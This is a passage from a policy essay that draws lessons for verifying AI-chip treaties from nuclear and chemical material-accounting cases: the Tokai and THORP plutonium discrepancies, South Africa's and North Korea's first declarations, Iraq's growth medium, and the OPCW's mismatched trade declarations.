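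North Korea, which was in its own dispute with the IAEA over its declared plutonium, accused the agency of double standards. The complaint, which the IAEA circulated to all members as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), is hostile, but it includes the agency's answer that it had known about the material and still had it under safeguards.

The operator shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, eight years after the plant opened and two and a half years after the publicity, it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The explanation turned out to be innocent, but the remaining uncertainty was about one significant quantity.

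### The shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant

In January 2003, Japan disclosed a larger discrepancy at the reprocessing plant on the same site. Since 1977 the plant had extracted about 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, 206 kg less than expected.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission explains this as a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, which is not strictly MUF. It is the gap between what a sender says it shipped and what the recipient measures. The senders were nuclear power stations, which had used computer codes to calculate how much plutonium their fuel should contain. The reprocessing plant could measure the plutonium only after cutting up the fuel and dissolving it.

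The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the government's final explanation, published that April. Of the 206 kg, 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed in storage, and 12 kg had probably stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel. The science ministry linked the remaining 59 kg to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces.

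The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8% of the plutonium the plant should have received, so an error in the calculations could plausibly explain it. It is also more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could have calculated the other figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is hard to measure. The estimates had also changed since January, when an official put the unmeasured plutonium in waste water at 94 kg, according to Dawn.

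The IAEA had known of a problem for years. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. The results, which reached Japan in 1998, did not match the operator's declarations. Further studies followed while the plant was closed. In January 2003, the IAEA said it "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any material. Reaching a final figure took seven years from the sampling agreement, even with a cooperative government and inspectors at the plant.

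### The leak at THORP

THORP was a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2004, a pipe began to leak radioactive liquid just above an accountancy tank, where staff measured the material entering the process. The leak started before 28 August, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, and worsened in January 2005 when the pipe broke completely.

There was an early sign of the leak in the accounts between July and August 2004, when the shipper/receiver difference was slightly outside its normal range. According to a US Department of Energy bulletin on the accident, the safeguards staff were not concerned by such a small deviation. In March 2005 the difference became too large to dismiss. The company learned of the leak on 20 April, at least eight months after it began.

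By that time, 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a shielded cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives the contents as 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. By either estimate, the plutonium amounted to at least 20 significant quantities.

The shipper/receiver difference finally alerted the company to the leak, which the safety equipment had failed to detect. A gauge that should have shown liquid collecting under the pipe was stuck at 0.2 metres, and when staff reset it remotely the reading jumped to 1.8 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Operators had also found uranium in samples from the cell but failed to act on it.

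But the accounts were too slow for safeguards. The IAEA usually aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, because a state might need only one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into metal for a weapon. The plutonium at THORP was still dissolved with spent fuel, for which the usual goal is three months, and the accounts did not meet that goal either.

### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

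The IAEA has long told its critics that it doesn't rely on the balance alone. The 1972 model agreement lists containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Containment means walls, containers and seals that make it hard to remove material unnoticed, and surveillance mostly means cameras. If the seals are intact and the cameras show no unusual movements, measurement error becomes a much more likely explanation for a positive MUF.

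This reply works quite well for THORP, because the plutonium was on the floor of a heavily shielded cell and nobody could have carried it away. The reply is weaker where material leaves by an ordinary route. A camera can show a waste drum leaving a plant, but someone still has to measure how much plutonium is in it. Japan's government made the same argument about surveillance and seals, and CNIC answered that material balances remain the core of the system. The model agreement ranks them the same way.

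The agency's other answer is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator updates the figures continually and closes a balance much more often. If the plant in the example closed a balance every week for 50 weeks, it would process 160 kg per balance, and a 1% error would be 1.6 kg. Inspectors could set the threshold at 4.9 kg and expect one false alarm in about twenty years. If the state took 8 kg in a single week, inspectors would have about a 97% chance of detecting it.

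That calculation leaves out the plutonium still in the tanks and pipes. Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators can't do one every week. They have to estimate the contents of running equipment instead, which adds more error.

A state could also take only 160 grams a week. Each loss would be a tenth of the weekly sigma, but they would total 8 kg in a year. Adding up the weekly results would help if the errors were random, because the sigma of the total would be about 11 kg. If the errors came from one badly calibrated instrument, sigma would be 80 kg, as in the annual balance.

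In 2001, staff from THORP's operator and from Euratom, the European inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting at the plant as "fully operational". Lyman calls that claim a bluff. That may be too harsh, because the system could have been running without staff acting promptly on its results. The August 2004 deviation suggests that the staff's response was at least as much to blame as the measurements.

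An older study from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concluded that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need additional capabilities to meet the detection goals. The system at Rokkasho was meant to supply them. Lyman found no report claiming that the system could meet the goals, and its designers credited their success mainly to open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. A treaty body could not count on such cooperation from a state trying to cheat. There has also been little recent experience to settle the question, because Japan recovered no additional plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association.

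*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest system, which combines accounting at declared sites with wider powers to look for undeclared ones. That is reassuring, but the known failures would not include a diversion that stayed within measurement error.

### Items that inspectors can count

Much nuclear material never passes through a plant like these. Fresh reactor fuel, for example, comes in bundles of sealed rods called assemblies. The IAEA classifies material as items if it consists of individually identifiable units, and as bulk if it is loose, like a liquid or powder.

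For an area that contains only items, MUF should be zero, with no sigma to calculate or threshold to choose. If the records list 200 fuel assemblies and inspectors find 199, they have an anomaly to investigate. The cause may be a clerical mistake, but it can't be an inaccurate scale.

Finished AI chips are much more like fuel assemblies than plutonium solution. They don't evaporate, stick to pipes or mix with waste, and two careful people who count the same rack should get the same number. If a data centre declares 50,000 chips and inspectors find 49,990, there should be a specific explanation for each of the ten missing chips, such as a repair order. At a plutonium plant, the same 0.02% difference would be too small to notice.

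The comparison depends on records that identify each chip. The IAEA's definition of bulk material also covers large numbers of small units, such as fuel pellets, that aren't individually identified. Chips listed only as a total would fall into that category. The draft chip treaties let states leave out identifiers they don't have, so part of the existing stock might initially be accounted for as bulk material.

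Nuclear operators file an itemised list when they take a physical inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential equivalent for data centres, covering chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now, mainly because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report. That body would exist under a chip treaty, so this objection applies mostly to voluntary schemes.

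A state can hide the removal of an item such as a fuel assembly by replacing it with a dummy, or by borrowing another from a different site while inspectors are visiting. A data centre could likewise fill some of its racks with old or broken chips, or truck in working ones the night before a count. The IAEA deals with borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time. For chips, inspectors could also compare identifiers between sites and run a short computation on a sample to check whether the hardware performs as declared.

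The Tokai shortfall arose when material changed from one category to the other. The plant could count the fuel assemblies it received, but once it dissolved them it had to measure their plutonium as a liquid, and the measurements disagreed with the reactor calculations. Chips change category in the opposite direction. Before packaging, outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from wafers and yields, and a wrong yield is a systematic error because it affects the estimate for every wafer. Inspectors can avoid this error by counting the finished packages as they leave the plant.

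## South Africa and North Korea: testing a first declaration against production history

Inspectors can count only the chips that leave a plant after inspections begin. Earlier chips will already be in data centres, warehouses or scrapyards, and the treaty body's first figure for them will come from the state itself. If the state leaves out 50,000 chips, every later balance can still add up, because those chips were never in the accounts. This is the opening inventory problem. The only way to check the opening figure is to draw up the same kind of balance for the years before the accounts began.

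The IAEA first tried to test whole countries' declarations against production history in the early 1990s, in South Africa and North Korea. South Africa's case took several years and ended well, while North Korea's is still open.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in October it gave the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material. According to *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, a team of seven worked on the list for four years. The list included hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. The government did not mention that some of this uranium had come from six nuclear bombs and the core of a seventh, which it had secretly dismantled. It did not have to explain what the material had been for, but it did have to declare all of it. Other states wanted assurance that it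 had, and the IAEA's General Conference asked for a check that the list was complete.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant divides it into a small amount of richer product and a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails. Enrichment only moves uranium-235 around, so the totals should match:

*uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails*

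South Africa had two enrichment plants. A pilot plant made highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 1978 to 1989, with a two-year break because of technical problems, and a semi-commercial plant made low-enriched uranium for power stations. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) acknowledged an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance at both plants. The direction of the discrepancies was consistent with uranium-235 missing from the inventory.

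The tails were the likely cause. The operator had measured its HEU properly, but it considered the tails almost worthless and had no formal programme for measuring them. A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails needs about 218 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg of 90% HEU, and it produces about 217 kg of tails. An error of 0.02 percentage points in the tails measurement shifts the balance by 43 grams of uranium-235. Over 700 kg of HEU, that adds up to 30 kg, which is more than the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity for HEU.

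The operator also gave inspectors its own yearly figures for material unaccounted for, but the inspectors set them aside as too uncertain. The plant's managers had lacked instruments to measure uranium inside the equipment and had not wanted to stop production to drain it.

Neither of the IAEA's two main reports puts a number on the discrepancy. An outside estimate in Cochran's 1993 draft paper, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put it at about two bombs' worth. In September 1992, the agency said it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. Because the discrepancy was unresolved, that was a much weaker statement than saying the inventory was complete.

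### Reconstructing fifteen years of output

Inspectors therefore tried a second method, estimating how much HEU the pilot plant could have made. This did not depend on the tails measurements, but it needed detailed records. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, though many went back to the mid-1970s.

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained the accounts of both plants, the history of imports and other flows, and electricity consumption since 1980. From the daily records they could see which separation units had been running, what went into them and what came out. They estimated losses, including chemical losses peculiar to this plant's process gas, and added up what it could have produced over its lifetime. The electricity figures were a partial check,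 because a plant that secretly ran during a supposed shutdown would have used power.

One of the inspectors, identified as Rich, describes the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The team did the sums with hand calculators. Rich made his estimate before he knew how much HEU South Africa had declared, so he could not have adjusted his assumptions to match it.

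The exercise would have been worthless if the records had been forged. According to PNNL, inspectors took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which tested the ink and paper and agreed on the dates. Rich had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the individual operators who filled them in.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the declared HEU was consistent with what the pilot plant could have made. It also reported that, after four more visits, inspectors had reduced the plant's uranium-235 discrepancy to a level they considered normal for historical data. Re-examining the records of HEU recovered after the plant closed was particularly helpful, according to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, an account by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos.

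The semi-commercial plant took longer. Inspectors modelled its operation day by day and found a period when the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails than the accounts did. The accountants had used inaccurate nominal values, and samples from the stored tails confirmed the operating records. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

Outsiders could not reconstruct the output so closely. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had made the equivalent of 735 kg of 90% HEU, plus or minus 53 kg. That margin is about 7%, but it amounts to most of a bomb's worth, since Cochran judged the total to be enough for 12 bombs. The IAEA had thousands of records that should have allowed a better estimate, but it published no error range, so outsiders cannot tell how much HEU could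 have gone unnoticed.

### How far South Africa cooperated

President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993. Inspectors then compared the records of the arms company that had built the bombs with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the HEU. They concluded that all the HEU had gone back to the corporation before the safeguards agreement came into force, the last of it only ten days before.

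The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains the 1993 result differently. It says the figures agreed because inspectors were now counting weapons HEU that South Africa had not reported before. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's audit, which reported that the HEU was already in the declared stock. If the audit is right, South Africa's list of material was complete even while the government was concealing what the material had been used for.

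South Africa's early cooperation had limits. In 1992, acting on a tip, inspectors visited a corrugated metal building at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site to prepare for one. Von Baeckmann and colleagues recall that officials readily allowed the visit but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there.

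After the announcement, the government gave the agency a letter promising access to any place at any time. It also made former plant staff available, including scientists who had worked on the chemical losses. Rich says "we would've had no chance" without their help.

South Africa kept the names of its foreign uranium suppliers secret and withheld the shipping documents, so inspectors had to check those imports against the country's own records and samples. It had also kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, which the programme's staff had regarded as ordinary metal. Until its statement for 2010, the IAEA did not include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

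### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods. It claimed to have done this in a single operation in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The fuel came from a small reactor at Yongbyon that had been running since 1986.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and took samples of its plutonium and waste. North Korea agreed to this voluntarily and, according to the inspectors interviewed by PNNL, did not realise how much the samples would reveal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the samples contradicted the declaration.

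The first was the age of the plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. Ignoring the americium's own slow decay:

*years since separation = 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)*

One year after plutonium is separated from spent fuel, it contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years it contains about 10, and after three years about 16. The ratios in the samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although it had declared only the 1990 operation.

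The second contradiction was in the proportion of plutonium-240, which rises as fuel spends longer in a reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the same proportion, but North Korea's did not. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared them to two mismatched gloves whose partners were missing, meaning that there had to be undeclared plutonium and undeclared waste. The third contradiction was that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had contained more plutonium.

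This was strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but inspectors could not tell from it how much was missing. A trace on a glove box has the same isotopes whether the batch weighed ten grams or ten kilograms. Inspectors considered that North Korea might have processed more fuel from an old research reactor, which would add a few tens of grams at most, or more from the Yongbyon reactor, which could add several kilograms.

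North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some officials thought this kind of explanation could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes.

### The waste and the reactor core

The missing waste offered a way to find out the amount of undeclared plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An undeclared 10 kg would leave about 2,000 cubic metres, which is difficult to hide.

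American satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites near the plant. One was a waste site covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building that inspectors had visited in September 1992, when they saw a single storey containing military equipment. Older pictures showed a lower storey, since buried, and trenches leading to it from the plant.

The IAEA asked to take samples at both places. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, which its agreements allow when a state's information is inadequate. It had never demanded one at an undeclared site. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) then informed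 the Security Council that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement.

The fuel in the reactor in 1994 offered one more chance to settle the question. The reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, and North Korea may have removed some or all of its fuel then. If the 1994 fuel was the original load, as North Korea maintained, its irradiation should have matched the reactor's whole operating history, while fuel loaded in 1989 would have had less. To check, inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods from chosen positions in the core.

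North Korea instead unloaded the reactor around the clock, using a machine unknown to Western intelligence, and afterwards offered samples from the storage pond. Inspectors could still count the rods, but they no longer knew where in the core each one had been, so they could learn little about the reactor's past by measuring them.

Outside estimates remained wide. Albright put the plutonium North Korea might already have separated at 6 to 13 kg, and warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low. The fuel unloaded in 1994 contained another 25 kg, give or take 8 kg. That 32% error, compared with 7% in the outside estimate for South Africa, came mainly from uncertainty about how North Korea had run the reactor.

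In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium programme. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the deal postponed inspection of the waste sites for at least five to seven years. Fischer argues that the United States in effect accepted not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had in return for stopping further production. The inspection never took place. The IAEA reported in 2022, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, that it had not had access to any site in North Korea since April 2009.

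### The Additional Protocol

These two cases and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the IAEA to rewrite its rules. In May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors information about the state's whole nuclear industry from mines to waste, short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and reports on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples outside declared locations, so they no longer depend on the kind of consent that North Korea gave in 1992.

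The board also made a change that needed no new treaty text. In 1993 it accepted information from a third party for the first time, when it looked at the satellite pictures of North Korea. In a further interview with PNNL, Rich considers this more important than the board's support for the special inspection, because the agency has routinely used such information ever since.

The protocol is less helpful for checking past production. Hooper argues in his IAEA article that a state must hand over any surviving records that bear on its present declaration. But he concedes that checking a first declaration may require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide, even under the protocol. South Africa volunteered that access. A chip treaty could require it by giving inspectors the right to interview former plant staff and to see production records from before the treaty.

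### How far back to go for chips

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nuclear inspectors have to go back to the start of a programme. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner. Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in 8-bit computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year. If that rate continued and nobody retired any chips, those more than three years old would provide about 6% of capacity, and those more than five years old less than 1%.

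The older years are worth checking because the MIRI researchers' point about numbers mattering more than shares applies here too. If a state has chips equivalent to 10 million H100s, those more than five years old would be equivalent to about 84,000, nearly enough for one of the 100,000-chip training runs that worry Scher and Thiergart. Chips also wear out slowly. If 5% failed each year, 74% would still work after six years. For a treaty that starts soon, going back to 2020, when Nvidia launched the A100, the H100's predecessor, would be safer.

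The records may not last that long. American rules generally require exporters and importers to keep their records for five years, the same period as in South Africa's safeguards agreement. Under those rules, a firm could soon destroy its records of the first H100s, which went on sale in 2022. Governments could prevent this by ordering firms to preserve their records while a treaty is still being negotiated. The most valuable records would be foundries' wafer test results, which contain the actual yields, along with packaging logs, disposal records and vendors' invoices with serial numbers.

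Physical traces would not replace these records. Separating plutonium leaves large volumes of waste that inspectors can date and measure, but a chip plant's scrap reveals little about how many working chips it shipped. Electricity use would not help much either if the foundry also makes phone processors. A date code on a chip's package can show roughly when it was made, but inspectors have to find the chip first.

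If a state with its own foundries had lost or withheld the test results, the treaty body would have to estimate past output from the plants' capacity. Even with an error as small as Cochran's 7%, an estimate of one million chips would be uncertain by about 70,000.

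## Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention: testing declarations against suppliers' records

When a state has lost or withheld its own records, its foreign suppliers may still have theirs. In the 1990s, UN inspectors used evidence of this kind to expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required its members to report their trade in certain chemicals every year, so that officials can compare the exporting state's figures with the importing state's. These are the closest treaty precedents for testing a chip declaration against vendor and export data, and they had very different results.

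### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. It admitted only to basic military research between 1986 and 1990, by a staff of ten who had written ten papers.

To make a biological weapon from bacteria, a state has to grow them in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. A weapons plant would need tonnes of it, far more than the small amounts hospitals use to test patient samples. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the medium and equipment Iraq had acquired. It used inspections, talks with Iraqi officials and information from friendly governments, according to UNSCOM text archived by FAS, an American scientists' organisation.

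The United Nations (1995) published the results that April. An Iraqi government purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which were still in storage in Iraq:

*39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes in storage = 17 tonnes unaccounted for*

According to Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, the imports would have lasted nearly two centuries, and the missing 17 tonnes alone 85 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

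Iraq offered a series of explanations, and UNSCOM found problems with each of them.

| Iraq's explanation | Problem |
|---|---|
| The agency bought the medium for hospital laboratories | The order left out the types that hospitals use most |
| The quantity and the packaging were a one-off mistake | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found other large packages |
| The missing 17 tonnes went to hospitals in 1989 | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents it offered as proof |
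| Rioters destroyed all of it after the war, along with the records | By Iraq's account, none had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad |

The packaging was particularly hard to explain. Medium spoils soon after it is opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of up to 1 kg, but Iraq had imported it in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Its health ministry had also kept buying small packs through its own import office. In one case it ordered a few kilograms of two kinds of medium only months after the other agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of them. When the riots had supposedly wiped out the hospitals' supplies, nobody sent them any of the 22 tonnes in storage.

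Suppliers' evidence contradicted Iraq on other purchases as well. Iraq denied trying to order strains of anthrax suited to weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt to UNSCOM. Iraq also claimed that a factory at Al Hakam made only animal feed. A supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a sophisticated air filtration system for the laboratories there, of a kind useful for work with infectious agents. Iraq denied placing the order, and when inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page.

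The balance could not show what had happened to the missing medium. UNSCOM concluded from all of this evidence only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the medium to make biological weapons agents. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which later examined the background to the 2003 war, quotes a firmer assessment by UNSCOM that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

Iraq had a strong reason to settle the matter, because the Security Council would not consider lifting its embargo on Iraqi oil until UNSCOM was satisfied. By June 1995, UNSCOM had a good picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of its report that month. The biological programme was the main gap. The United Nations (1995) reported that Iraq had indicated it could resolve UNSCOM's concerns about this programme,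 but only after UNSCOM agreed that all the other areas were closed.

The balance helped to force Iraq to admit, on 1 July, that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in an offensive programme. Iraq also provided information about the 17 tonnes of medium, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), but still denied having put the agents into weapons. It admitted that only in August, after Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM then received a large collection of documents, and its October report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), explained how the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations.

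### Unresolved balances and the 2003 war

UNSCOM never finished accounting for Iraq's biological weapons program. In January 1999, it told the Security Council that it could not present a material balance for the program because it had no firm basis for either side of the balance (United Nations, 1999). It was also still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases.

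Over the next four years, American and British leaders increasingly treated these unresolved figures as evidence of hidden weapons. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had not accounted for material sufficient to make more than 25,000 litres of anthrax.

Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA and now led the UN's new inspection team, described a similar problem with chemical bombs. Iraq had declared using 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, Blix warned the Security Council not to assume that this agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

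The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had done this in secret and could not prove it later.

A gap in a material balance has several possible components:

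*unaccounted for = hidden + used + destroyed without proof + errors in the records*

In 1995, UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had used the missing growth medium, and it had separate evidence of what the medium was for. Bush's argument in 2003 depended on the medium, or anthrax made from it, still existing. The material balance was no evidence that either did. Any medium left over from 1988 would have been about ten years past its guarantee, although anthrax spores made from it could have lasted much longer.

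UNSCOM had good reason to keep the accounts open, because Iraq had a duty to prove that it had destroyed its weapons and had lied for years. But failing to prove destruction is a different offence from keeping the weapons, and a treaty body should report the two separately.

Chip accounting will probably face the same difficulty. Suppose a state scrapped 40,000 chips before joining a treaty and kept no records. The MIRI draft counts only certified destruction, so even an honest state would have a gap of 40,000 chips that it could never close. The treaty body could at least give such a gap less weight as the chips age.

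The Iraq Survey Group also found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium. It found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium to make anthrax after 1991. A balance based on foreign suppliers' records would have left out all of the medium made in Iraq, just as Nvidia's invoices would leave out chips that a state made at home.

### Matching exports with imports under the Chemical Weapons Convention

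The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, compares suppliers' and buyers' figures every year. The convention lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, and most of the trade is in Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities. Each member must declare how much of each chemical it exported to and imported from every other country in the previous calendar year.

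The OPCW then compares the exporter's and importer's declarations and records a "transfer discrepancy" when they differ by more than a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kg and 1 tonne for Schedule 2. If a state declares 100 tonnes of exports of a Schedule 3 chemical and its customer declares 75 tonnes of imports, the OPCW ignores the difference. If the customer declares 60 tonnes, or nothing, the OPCW records a discrepancy.

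Most of the transfers that the OPCW compares do not match. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) and the OPCW's annual reports (2024, 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers compared | Discrepancies | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 767 | 517 | 67% | 85 |
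| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

From 2019, these figures cover only transfers above the threshold. Members declared 1,613 transfers for 2023, and about half were too small to compare.

The OPCW's reports give the number of discrepancies but not their total tonnage, though the thresholds allow a minimum estimate. In 2016, 370 of the discrepancies were in Schedule 3 chemicals, and each had to exceed 30 tonnes. Together they came to more than 11,100 tonnes, or at least 2.4% of the 464,897 tonnes of Schedule 3 exports that members declared, and the true figure could be much higher.

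### Why the figures differ

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of transfer discrepancies. Someone types a wrong digit, gives litres instead of kilograms, or writes "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

Other discrepancies arise even when neither state has made a mistake. A mixture that contains 30% or less of certain chemicals is exempt from declaration, but a state may set a stricter limit in its own law. In the OPCW's example, an exporter with a 10% limit declares 25.8 tonnes and an importer with a 30% limit declares 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne difference is in weaker mixtures that only the exporter had to count. States also sometimes mistakenly report the weight of a whole mixture instead of the weight of the listed chemical in it.

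Applying thresholds to individual companies causes similar problems. The convention's limits apply to a country's total trade, but some governments ask a company to report only if its own exports exceed the limit. The declared total can then omit the exports of several small companies. In another of the OPCW's examples, an exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes when its customer has received 2.6 tonnes.

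Some causes can create more than one discrepancy from a single shipment. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause one in each year. If an exporter names a transit country as the destination, the transit country seems to have failed to declare an import, and the real destination declares an import with no matching export. Goods that pass through a free port may not appear in the local government's figures at all.

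In one example, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own chemical registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. Both have correctly reported the same 58 tonnes, but the OPCW's system records three discrepancies totalling 116 tonnes.

Members did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant until the convention had been in force for eleven years. OPCW's voluntary *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) defined them as physical movements between countries, regardless of how customs paperwork records them, and excluded transit.

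Late filing adds to the problem, because a state's declaration can't be compared with its trading partner's until both have filed. In 2024, 26 of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations missed the deadline. Finally, a state sometimes rechecks its figures and finds nothing wrong. It can then select "not identified" as the cause on the OPCW's reply form, and the discrepancy remains.

### Attempts to reduce the discrepancies

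The OPCW (2012) acknowledged that about 75% of transfers had shown discrepancies since the convention began, and that this made it very difficult to monitor the data for signs of proliferation. By then, in a survey of 52 states that accounted for 97.8% of the trade by weight, 44 said they had fully adopted the 2008 definitions.

The OPCW also worked with the World Customs Organization, which maintains the international list of tariff codes. Since January 2017, the 33 most traded chemicals have had their own codes, so customs officers no longer record them under broader headings. The two organisations planned to add codes for another 15 from 2022.

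In 2017, the OPCW began giving every discrepancy a unique reference number. Two governments can use the number to discuss a case without mentioning the chemical, the quantity or each other's names. This matters because 73% of the pages that the OPCW received that year were classified. A chip treaty could copy this system to protect the names of vendors' customers. The OPCW also sends each state letters about its discrepancies, and in October 2024 it was still organising workshops on resolving them (OPCW, 2025).

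Clearer definitions and tariff codes have not been enough to resolve the discrepancies. The share of transfers with discrepancies fell from about 75% to 68% for 2014, but it was 70% for 2023, six years after the first new tariff codes took effect. Better codes may have led some countries to declare more trade before their trading partners did, which would hide some of the benefit.

### How much a mismatch can prove

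So many innocent discrepancies make it hard to find the ones caused by diversion. Suppose that 1% of the 807 transfers compared for 2023, or about 8, involved a diversion, and that every diversion caused a discrepancy. If 70% of the other 799 transfers had discrepancies for innocent reasons, that would add 559. Only 8 of the 567 discrepancies, or 1.4%, would then involve a diversion, barely more than the 1% of all transfers that did.

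If better records reduced the rate of innocent mismatches to 5%, there would be about 48 discrepancies, and the same 8 diversions would make up a sixth of them. The officials could then reasonably investigate every case. For a chip treaty, reducing innocent mismatches could therefore be as valuable as finding new sources of data.

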